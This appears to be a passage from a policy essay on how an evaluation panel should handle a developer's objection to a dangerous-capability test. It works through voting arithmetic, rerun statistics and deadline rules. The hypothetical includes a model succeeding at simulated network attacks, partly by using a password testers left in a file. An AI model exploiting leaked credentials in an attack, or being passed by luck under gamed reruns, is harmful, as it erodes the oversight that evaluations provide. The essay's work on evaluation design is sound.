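In a hypothetical case, an evaluation body has tested a model that its developer plans to release in seven days. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated network attack, and the specification requires stronger safeguards if the success rate is 20% or higher. The developer objects that in two of the successful attempts, the model used a password that the testers had left in a file by mistake. Excluding those two attempts leaves one success in eight, which is below the threshold.

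The objection raises a question of fact, whether the model used the password, and a question of judgement, whether the test was realistic anyway, since real companies also leave passwords in files. The developer's expert is the best person to ask whether the model used the password, but has a large interest in whether the panel decides the test was realistic.

If the expert is allowed to advise, the factual question could take only an hour to settle. The expert shows the testers where the model opened the file, and the testers remove the password and run ten more attempts over two days. The panel then decides without the expert in the room.

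The panel should agree on the number of reruns before it sees any results, because each extra rerun gives a model another chance to pass by luck. A model that truly succeeds 30 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of passing a rerun by succeeding no more than once in ten attempts. If the developer can demand a second rerun after the model fails the first, the chance of passing at least one rises to about 28 per cent.

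If an expert employed by the developer has one of seven votes, and four are needed to uphold the finding, that expert decides whether the developer's model passes whenever the other six members split evenly. If each of the six is equally likely to vote either way, this happens in 20 of 64 possible combinations, or 31 per cent. Even if each has a 70 per cent chance of upholding the finding, it happens 19 per cent of the time.

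The panel would get the same information from an industry expert who advised without voting. Letting a slightly biased expert decide can produce better decisions than taking the expert's advice, but an expert whose employer could lose a month of sales is probably more than slightly biased. Removing the vote leaves six voting members, so the panel also needs a rule for ties.

Limiting the expert to written evidence gives the panel a record that outsiders can later compare with its decision, and it gives the expert less opportunity to charm or wear down the members. But each exchange may take a day. If the testers can't find the file from the first memo and need two days for a rerun, the week could end with a mistaken finding still uncorrected, and the developer would lose sales because of somebody else's error.

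The panel could let the expert explain facts in person, with minutes taken, and argue about realism and thresholds only in writing. This combination is close to the heart specialists' rule, and for a dispute like this one it seems better than any of the three arrangements alone.

The rule for what happens when the panel runs out of time may matter more than the expert's role. If the model can go on sale when the panel misses its deadline, as in the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the developer gains from raising a complicated objection late in the week. If the model has to wait until the panel finishes, the testers have less reason to hurry. One short, fixed extension would limit both problems.

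The evaluator could also publish its finding and the developer's objection together. METR has shown that an outside body can publicly disagree with a developer about whether a model crossed a threshold. But its review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date in question, and a customer deciding whether to use a new model would need such a review within days.
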